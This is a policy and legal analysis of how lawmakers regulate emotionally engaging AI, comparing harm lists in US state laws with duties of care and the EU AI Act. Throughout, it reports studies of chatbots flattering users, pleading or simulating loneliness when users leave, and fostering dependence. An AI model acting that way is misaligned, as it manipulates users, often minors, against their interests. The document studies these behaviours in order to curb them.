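# Duties of care and lists of prohibited harms as ways to regulate emotionally engaging AI

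## What emotionally engaging AI does, and two ways to write rules for it

Emotionally engaging AI is software that people talk to for company, comfort or affection as well as for information. One form is the companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, which keeps up a human-like relationship with a user across many conversations. Another is the general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, which is sold for many tasks but which some people also treat as a friend. Lawmakers paid little attention to either until 2025. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025, after several deaths that families blamed on chatbots.

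Lawmakers can write such rules in two broad ways. They can list the outputs and features a provider must prevent, or they can require the provider to meet a general standard of conduct, such as reasonable care. Which approach suits these products depends a good deal on how they affect people, and how quickly.

Most emotional use of AI happens on general-purpose assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% of them every week. Of that third, 68% used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% used a product made for companionship. Yet emotional use is a small share of what assistants do. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*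 (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. A law confined to companion apps would therefore miss most emotional use, while a law covering every assistant would apply mainly to requests for facts and help with writing.

### The features that create attachment

Psychologists use "attachment" for a bond with someone or something that a person seeks out for safety when distressed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that users of AI companions show the four usual signs of attachment: they keep the chatbot close, grieve when they lose it, go to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it in other parts of their lives, though De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the last is thin. De Freitas proposes that users become attached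 because a companion responds to what they say, seems to empathise, approves, does not judge, and is available at any hour. No other object of attachment fully combines these features, since friends are not always available and sometimes criticise, while a dog cannot tell its owner that she was right. In one survey that De Freitas reports, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who choose each product.

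Much of this is deliberate. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) lists the design choices: a named character with a steady personality, memory of earlier conversations, intimacy that deepens in stages, and training that rewards continued use. The experimental evidence that memory drives emotional engagement is weak. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats and others a model without it. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but had little other effect. A warm manner made the chatbot feel personal even to participants whose version had no memory of earlier chats.

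There is better evidence about flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm whatever the user thinks or has done. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In its experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave 500 people short, unlabelled chats with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Of the participants, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that trains its models on user ratings may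 well make them flattering even if no one there intends it.

Companions also send messages that express affection and need. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with companions, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The interviews and excerpts included messages that coaxed the user to keep talking, appealed for the user's care and pushed the relationship to a more intense stage. Because the sample was small and recruited largely through online forums, the study can show that such messages occur but not how often. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), an audit of popular companion apps, found that the apps gave manipulative replies to 37% of farewells.

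De Freitas suggests that a machine's plea can keep people from leaving because humans have, separate from attachment, an urge to look after whoever seems distressed. When a companion's message simulates loneliness at parting, the user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need them. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the posts that Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) collected from Replika forums for *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, in which users described guilt at deleting or merely neglecting their companions. Knox and colleagues add that a relationship with a companion has no natural endpoint, so the user has to choose when to end it.

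Some systems start conversations themselves. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares assistants and companions that send unprompted messages. The assistants needed a useful reason to send one, such as a suggestion that suited the user's priorities. Miru, a companion app, could send a light greeting just because there had been a long silence. N.E.K.O, another companion, invited users to play small games, and if they refused, it waited longer before inviting them again. It did stop contacting users for a while after they said goodbye.

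Providers hold most of these controls. Lange recounts that Replika's maker removed sexual role-play in February 2023, after which users described their companion as a different person, and that an OpenAI update in April 2025 made ChatGPT markedly more flattering until the company reversed it within days. This control helps regulators, because a law can require a provider to change a setting. But it is limited, as Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, because a chatbot's human-likeness comes mainly from language itself and can appear without anyone designing it.

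### Why the effect builds over many conversations

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment in which Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", meaning that its output included jokes, professed feelings and signs of personal interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

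In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people grew more attached to the chatbot and wanted it more, even though they enjoyed it less. Their sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used to measure separation distress, increased over that time and increased faster with the warm versions. Moderately warm versions drew people in the most, and the warmest version put some people off. After a month, warmth had brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

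A second trial shows that repetition matters. A month after 1,506 other people had a single conversation with the chatbot, its warmth had made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship, though it had among the daily users. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more developed the pattern of rising want and falling enjoyment. With a warm version and emotional topics together, the figure was one in 11. The participants were ordinary adults in a supervised study, so the numbers may not carry over to teenagers or people in crisis. A reviewer who read any one of the daily users' ten-minute chats would probably have found little to object to.

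Flattery also affects people gradually. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people discuss personal matters over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. Those who used the flattering version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, but they came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. In a separate study, even a single flattering chat made people expect a harder time being understood by a friend.

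The evidence on longer-term effects is of a weaker kind. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use, more companionship-seeking and more self-disclosure at follow-up. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, and time spent with other people statistically accounted for most of that link. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The associations are small, and a survey cannot rule out that people who were already withdrawing turned to the app. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment, but on ChatGPT users who mostly wanted help with tasks. They blocked AI assistants for 625 people, some for two weeks and some for one day. The two-week group became slightly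 less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people face to face. Some had asked a friend or colleague the question they would otherwise have typed.

Teo and colleagues call the result of such processes "emergent vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that arise through the interaction and that nobody could have identified in the user at the outset. A law that protects only people who are vulnerable when they sign up will not cover these weaknesses.

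### What users gain

AI companions have real but uneven benefits. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to a companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching videos or keeping a journal. The relief came from feeling heard. It recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support and 18% to practise social interaction. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide.

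A trial at the University of British Columbia was less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may have kept no memory between sessions.

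Fraser and colleagues warn against treating users as ill or deluded. Most users know they are talking to software, loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and companions often supplement human relationships instead of replacing them. Rules are hard to write because the same qualities produce both the benefits and the harms. De Freitas suggests keeping availability, validation and empathic replies, and removing simulated distress and attempts to make users feel guilty for leaving.

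### Rules and standards

A lawmaker who accepts that line must still choose whether to write it as what legal theorists call a rule or a standard. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the lawmaker decides what speed is allowed before anyone drives. A requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable on that road in that weather.

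The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as one about cost. Rules usually cost more to write, since someone has to investigate and decide in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply, since everyone who wants to act lawfully, and every judge who reviews what they did, has to work out the content afresh. How often the law comes into play therefore matters a great deal. Let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* per application, let a standard cost *S* and *s*, and let *n* be the number of applications. The rule is cheaper overall when

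*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, that is, when *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

If a rule costs $1 million more to draft and saves $1,000 each time someone applies it, it recovers the extra cost after 1,000 applications. Working out the answers in advance is therefore worthwhile when the same conduct recurs often, but wasteful when cases are rare and unlike one another.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it demands, which again favours rules. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, since a rule may be one line long and a court applying a standard may weigh dozens of circumstances.

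For emotionally engaging AI, a harm list corresponds to a rule, because it names the specific outputs, features or practices a provider must prevent or avoid. An open-ended legal duty corresponds to a standard, because courts or regulators decide case by case what it requires. It can be a duty of care (to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), a duty of loyalty (not to put the company's interests ahead of those of the person relying on it) or a duty to serve a child's best interests. These matches are inexact. For example, a list that forbids "manipulative" messages contains a standard, because someone must still decide what counts as manipulation.

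Kaplow's test supports a specific ban in some cases and a general duty in others. Huge numbers of people say goodbye to AI companions every night, in much the same words, so a ban on guilt appeals at that moment would soon justify the work of drafting it. But it would miss similar tactics, such as hinting at a secret just as the user is leaving. Gradual dependence is harder to define in a rule, since no one has established how many minutes or months are too many. Fraser and colleagues favour adding a general duty of care to specific safeguards, partly because the risks go beyond discrete harmful outputs and are hard to predict. However, a provider may not learn what the duty required until a court or regulator has ruled.

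The oldest open-ended duty in this field is the one behind negligence, the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation for carelessness. A claimant has to establish four elements:

- **Duty:** the law required the defendant to take reasonable care towards people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
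- **Causation:** the breach brought about the claimant's harm, and the harm was of a foreseeable kind.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as a physical injury.

A legislature can also create a duty of care that a regulator enforces before anyone has been hurt.

### The goodnight example

The goodnight example is a hypothetical case on which to test both kinds of rule.

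A 15-year-old says goodnight to a companion chatbot each evening. Each time, the chatbot answers that it will be lonely and asks the user to stay. Over three months, nightly use grows from 30 minutes to 90. No message mentions sex or self-harm.

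## American state laws that list prohibited outputs and features

In 2025, New York and California passed two of the first American statutes on companion chatbots. Both deal mainly with the risks that a chatbot will encourage suicide or self-harm and that a user will mistake it for a person. Neither would have stopped the chatbot in the goodnight example from telling a 15-year-old that it would be lonely. The lists of prohibited harms that states enacted in 2026 cover much more of the relationship between user and chatbot, and Connecticut's list describes the chatbot's statement in that example almost exactly.

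A harm list includes a definition of the products the law covers, exemptions for some of them, and an age trigger, which determines when a provider (usually called an "operator" in these statutes) must treat a user as a minor. It also names the outputs and features the law restricts and sets the strength of the obligation. A law may ban an output outright, require "reasonable measures" against it, or require only that the provider keep a protocol, meaning a set procedure for handling a certain kind of conversation. A law with a long list can therefore require less of providers than one with a short list if its obligations are weaker.

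### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a company that meant to build a research tool may still have built a companion chatbot.

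The definition has three exemptions. The first covers any bot "used only for" customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The second covers video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. The third covers voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce outputs likely to provoke an emotional response.

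The provider must tell every user that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the provider must publish the details online. Because the duty is to maintain a protocol, one harmful reply does not by itself prove a breach, though it may suggest that the protocol was poor. From July 2027, providers must also report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made.

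A user whom the provider *knows* to be a minor gets three further protections. The provider must disclose that the user is talking to AI. At least every three hours, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. The list appears not to cover a written sexual scene that gives the minor no such instruction. The knowledge requirement is also weak, because a provider that never learns its users' ages has fewer duties to them.

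The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies SB 243 as the first of these laws with protections tailored to minors. Those protections would do little in the goodnight example. A provider that knew the user's age would have to disclose that the chatbot was AI, but the sessions, which last 90 minutes at most, would end before the break reminder was due.

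### New York's 2025 law and the coverage of assistants

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It imposes few duties and has no special rules for minors. A provider's protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1701*). At the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day), and at least every three hours while it continues, the provider must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1702*, 2026).

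The definition is narrower than California's. In the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an "AI companion" is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep it going;
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user;
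- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The word "and" joins the three, so a chatbot has to do all of them for the law to apply. A company whose companion remembers everything and talks about intimate matters, but waits for the user to bring up feelings, has a good argument that the law does not cover that companion.

The two states' exemptions also differ. California exempts a bot "used only for" productivity and similar tasks, while New York exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is unlikely to qualify for California's exemption but has a fair chance of qualifying for New York's.

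California's exemption depends on how people use the product, and the word "only" excludes products that people also use for other purposes. The British survey by Kirk and colleagues found that most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant, so people do not use such assistants only for productivity. An assistant that loses the exemption must still fit the law's definition, but a system that thousands of people already treat as a confidant is evidently capable of meeting social needs. Before Newsom signed the bill, the law firm Crowell warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the measure could cover chatbots with a mainly business purpose, such as a "study buddy" that encourages students.

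New York's wording focuses on the company's own plans and advertising. A company that designed and sold its assistant mainly as a work tool can keep the exemption no matter how many users confide in it. It could lose the exemption by advertising the assistant as a friend, but it can control its advertising far more easily than what people type. The 2025 law may therefore miss most of the conduct that prompted it. These are readings of the text, and a court could narrow California's exemption or New York's.

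### How the lists spread and grew

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, AB 1064, in the same year as SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that such a broad prohibition might in effect ban children from using conversational AI, and promised to work on a replacement.

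Other states then quickly passed their own laws. In May 2026, DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), a law firm's client alert, counted Connecticut as the seventh state with a companion chatbot law. Four months later, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve. As of September 1, the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. California and New York have each enacted a second law since, so the number of states is still twelve. Tobey and colleagues also found at least eight state laws that deal only with chatbots offering mental health care.

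All twelve states require providers to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues report that ten of them (all but Rhode Island and, at that date, New York) also gave minors extra protection, which lengthened the lists of prohibited outputs and features. These protections typically require the provider to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, stop the chatbot from prolonging use through features such as points and rewards, and prevent emotional manipulation and dependence.

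Washington's and Oregon's laws both restrict attempts to maximise a minor's engagement, according to DLA Piper. Washington's also covers manipulative techniques meant to keep a minor talking, such as encouraging the user to withdraw from family and friends or fostering emotional dependence, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, which compares the law with Connecticut's. Oregon applies its protections when a provider knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, for example because the user keeps mentioning ninth-grade homework. Oregon's law also requires providers to use clinical expertise when deciding how the chatbot responds to someone who continues to express suicidal thoughts after a first referral.

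Colorado's law covers more products than Washington's or Oregon's because it applies to any bot that simulates human conversation, whether or not it sustains a relationship. It is also more demanding about age, requiring providers to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages rather than wait for clues. The law restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as doctors, dietitians or lawyers. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect that these may shape enforcement. Such rules could specify which methods of estimating age are commercially reasonable, since the phrase itself does not identify them.

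### Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques

Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) forbids a provider to offer an AI companion to a user whom it knows or has reason to believe is a minor, unless it has put in place measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent conduct listed in the law. Lawyers have described the law in two incompatible ways. DLA Piper quoted a ban on providing companions to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" listed conduct, and Tobey and colleagues, who work at the firm, repeated that account in September. The enacted text contains no such ban, although an official summary of an earlier version of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) describes one based on what the companion is capable of.

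Almost any language model can produce almost any kind of text if a user tries hard enough, so under the earlier wording, one successful attempt to coax a chatbot into romance might have been enough to bar it from minors. For this reason, DLA Piper thought the law might work as a ban on chatbots for minors, and Newsom had raised the same worry about AB 1064. Under the enacted wording, compliance depends on how good the provider's safeguards are. However, the Act's provisions on companions refer to industry standards without identifying them, so a provider with poor safeguards could still comply if the whole industry's were equally poor.

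The Act's sections on AI companions take effect on January 1, 2027. Accounts of the start date vary because other parts take effect at different times. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* describes dates staggered from October 2026, but the October dates apply to other subjects, such as AI in hiring.

Their list for minors starts with crisis content: encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating or unlawful drinking and drug use. It also covers romantic or sexual interaction, unlicensed mental health services, and discouraging a minor from seeking help. Then it names eight manipulative techniques. A companion must not

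- prompt the user to come to it for emotional support or companionship;
- praise the user excessively;
- mimic a romantic relationship;
- simulate "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment" when the user wants to stop, cut down or delete the account;
- isolate the user from family and friends or foster "inappropriate emotional dependence";
- encourage the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
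- discourage breaks or suggest frequent returns;
- ask for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship.

The fourth item covers the chatbot in the goodnight example, but the whole group applies only to techniques "intended to extend interaction". A provider could reply that nobody intended the plea and that the model learned it in training. That defence is plausible because companies can make models flattering without meaning to.

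Some entries in the list are standards in Kaplow's sense. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act never defines "inappropriate emotional dependence", so someone will have to decide case by case when a teenager's attachment to a chatbot meets that description.

Connecticut's definition covers systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, which describes most general-purpose assistants. A chatbot is exempt as a business tool only if people use it solely for listed purposes and the company does not market it to consumers as a companion. A separate exemption covers narrow tools for a single task. Companies that supply a model for someone else's product are also exempt to the extent that they do not solely determine how the product uses it. A laboratory that licenses its model to a companion app may therefore have no obligations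 under the Act for that app, even if the model's training led the app to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

### California's second list

Newsom signed the promised replacement, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, including the "used only for" exemption, and so probably covers general-purpose assistants. It lists fourteen kinds of output that a provider must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. Several directly concern the chatbot's relationship with the child, including claims to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressions of romantic interest, claims to understand the child because of a special relationship, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

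SB 1119 also regulates chatbot settings for children. By default, push notifications must be off and the chatbot must not carry earlier conversations into new ones, with some allowance for users aged 16 and over. The defaults also limit each session to one hour and total use of one provider's chatbots to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults. The provider must either establish a user's age, starting with the age signals that app stores and operating systems supply, or give every user the child's protections. The law also requires risk assessments and independent audits, so it combines a harm list with a broader duty.

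Known minors may have no special protection under either SB 243 or SB 1119 for the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards them without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so those duties would end six months before the new list starts on July 1, 2027. The suicide protocol for all users will continue. Another bill to amend the same section, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026), was still before a committee in July 2026.

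### New York's S9051B

New York's second law goes furthest. The legislature passed it in June 2026, unanimously in the Assembly (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). The bill's text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets a start date of January 1, 2027 and names twelve categories of "unsafe" feature. The table pairs each with the nearest entry in the Connecticut and California lists.

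| New York S9051B (outright ban) | Connecticut (measures that meet industry standards) | California SB 1119 (reasonable measures) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or feels emotions | Claiming to be human; simulating distress when the user leaves | Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or an authority role | Mimicking a romantic relationship | Expressing romantic interest; claiming a special relationship |
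| Voicing personal opinions or emotional appeals | Simulating loneliness or guilt when the user leaves | Discouraging breaks |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Excessive praise meant to prolong use | Praise out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Prompting the user to seek emotional support from it | Encouraging reliance on it for emotional support |
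| Using health or personal information from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session | No equivalent | Memory off by default |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Contradicting the notice that it is not human | Claiming to be sentient |
| Other companionship features that the attorney general adds by regulation | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse | Encouraging any of these | Encouraging any of these |
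| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | The same | Discouraging the child from telling an adult; concealing use |
| Putting engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Optimising engagement in disregard of the list | No equivalent |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Romantic, erotic or sexual interaction | Obscene or sexual abuse material |

The first eight categories concern companionship or the pretence of it. In 2025, New York's legislature made asking unprompted emotional questions part of its definition of an AI companion, and in 2026 it listed the same behaviour as unsafe for minors.

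S9051B also closes the gap that the earlier law left for assistants. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It includes the 2025 definition of an AI companion as one example, but leaves out the paragraph containing the exemptions. It also replaces the earlier test of "primarily designed and marketed for" with a narrower one. Research and productivity tools are exempt only if their sole purpose is such work and they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", so a coding assistant that will also discuss a break-up is not exempt.

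A provider may offer the listed features only if it both does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is not one. A user whose age the provider has not checked therefore gets the restricted version by default. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, a provider cannot rely on a user's own claim to be an adult, although it can rely on a claim to be a child.

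New York's wording is also the strictest about results. It covers features that produce a listed output "at any point" during an interaction and does not mention reasonable measures. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum is concerned that one unexpected output might therefore make a provider liable. In California, a provider could cite careful testing and fixes in its defence.

Rules this strict can forbid useful replies. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may have to ignore the allergy because the child disclosed it in an earlier session. The Forum also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or flattery.

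The research on emotional engagement supports prohibiting some of the twelve categories more than others, with good evidence for flattery and weak evidence for memory, at least among adults. New York bans simulated distress, which De Freitas would also remove, but leaves it unclear whether much of the validation and empathy that De Freitas would keep is allowed.

### Lobbying over scope and exemptions

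Companies have good reason to fight over definitions, since one adverb can decide whether a law covers a product with hundreds of millions of users. In California, industry and child-safety groups both helped shape SB 1119, which regulates OpenAI among other companies. The Assembly committee reports that OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored the vetoed AB 1064, jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots in early 2026. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected that such rules should go through the legislature. SB 1119 then built on the measure's framework, and OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

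Other businesses wanted the bill to require less. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of several trade groups, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. By July, the committee had recorded three complaints. The Chamber's coalition found the obligations too prescriptive, the trade group TechNet objected to overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said the costs would fall hardest on start-ups.

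The final law changes the July version to address each objection. It requires audits every two years instead of annually, with the first for existing products due by 2029. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The overlapping duties in SB 243 are gone. None of these changes exempted general-purpose assistants. The sequence suggests that the lobbying worked, but it does not show which objections persuaded legislators.

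In New York, the debate was about assistants from the beginning. The Business Council complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of S9051B would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools and keep minors from technology they increasingly need. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, said the law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, and also objected on free speech grounds. The sponsors wrote the bill with the state's attorney general, Letitia James, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The industry lost on this point, as the enacted exemption for productivity tools is much narrower than the one in the 2025 law.

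### The case for lists

The strongest practical argument for a list is that it tells developers in advance what is prohibited. An engineer who reads that a companion chatbot must not simulate loneliness when a minor says goodbye knows what to change, while one told to take reasonable care of young users would need a lawyer and perhaps a psychologist, who might disagree. Parents also benefit because they can recognise a listed behaviour in a chat log without first proving that it hurt their child. Only concrete entries have these advantages, since a vague one such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" gives an engineer hardly more guidance than "reasonable care".

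States can also adopt lists quickly. Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws within a year of the first one taking effect, and DLA Piper observes that legislators have acted much earlier than they did with social media. A list applies from its start date, whereas a negligence claim is possible only after someone has suffered harm. States can also revise lists fairly quickly. California replaced SB 243's protections for minors eleven months after enacting them, and New York's attorney general can add new companionship features without new legislation. Moving quickly also has drawbacks, such as the possible six-month gap in California.

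A third advantage is that outsiders can test for a listed output, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit of farewells. A regulator could repeat the audit with accounts registered to 15-year-olds and compare providers on the same scale.

Suppose a chatbot makes a guilt appeal in a fraction *p* of farewells. The chance that a tester sees none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the tester sees none in 1,000 trials, then with 95% confidence *p* is below about 3/*n*, or 0.3%. That is strong evidence of reasonable measures but weaker evidence of compliance with an outright ban, because if 100,000 minors said goodnight to the chatbot in one evening, as many as 300 could still have received a guilt appeal.

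Tests of this sort work well for violations that appear in a single reply. Three months of slowly lengthening conversations are much harder to reproduce, and every reply in them might comply with the rules. California's time limits are one way around this problem, since anyone can check a two-hour limit, but a teenager can become dependent on a chatbot without exceeding it.

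## Bans on manipulation in the European Union and China

Most of the American laws list things a chatbot must not say or do to a minor. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, bans any AI system from manipulating users of any age, but only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion chatbot can make someone dependent for months without doing harm that a regulator could prove. China has a separate regulation for AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up emotional contact with the user.

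### The elements of the European ban

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a notice from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days later, explains them most fully. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission expects national authorities to draw on them.

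Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. Once a system is on the market or in use, a regulator has to establish four things:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to;
- they appreciably impair that person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made;
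- the distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The technique is probably the easiest of these to prove against a companion that pleads with users to stay. The Commission understands manipulative techniques as those that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine free choice, often by playing on psychological weaknesses. A user may notice the attempt and still be unable to resist it. The company need not have intended the manipulation, since a system can learn it from training data or human ratings. A provider therefore could not use lack of intent as a defence, though Connecticut's wording leaves that defence open. The Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate precautions.

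The distortion of behaviour has to be substantial. The Commission borrows a test from consumer law and asks how the technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, though an authority may consider the effect on a particular person when the manipulation is personalised. Staying ten minutes longer on one evening is trivial, but the tripling of nightly use over three months in the goodnight example is better evidence of substantial distortion.

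The requirement of an impaired decision is hard to apply to companion chatbots, because the Act refers to "a decision" and dependence grows out of many small choices. A user who knows that the chatbot is software and stays because the conversation is pleasant has arguably made an informed choice every time. The Commission's guidelines partly address this difficulty. Under the guidelines, it does not matter when the harm would occur, for instance with addiction-like behaviour, as long as it is reasonably likely to.

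Under Article 5(1)(b), a regulator must show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and must again show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The regulator does not have to show separately that a decision was impaired, since the people this ban protects already have less capacity to make decisions. This is therefore the easier ban to use for a 15-year-old. One of the Commission's examples is a human-like system that simulates emotional responses to children and so fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it.

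The Commission says loneliness is not a vulnerability under (b), because anyone may experience it and it is not a social or economic situation. A regulator acting for a lonely adult would therefore have to use (a), which also requires proof that the person's decision was impaired.

### Chatbots and harm that accumulates

The European ban has no exemption for productivity tools, so it largely avoids the disputes over definitions that occupied lobbyists in California and New York. The European Commission cites a general-purpose chatbot as an example of a system that could break the rule. The chatbot's provider must take feasible and proportionate measures, such as safer design, technical safeguards and user controls, against foreseeable manipulation.

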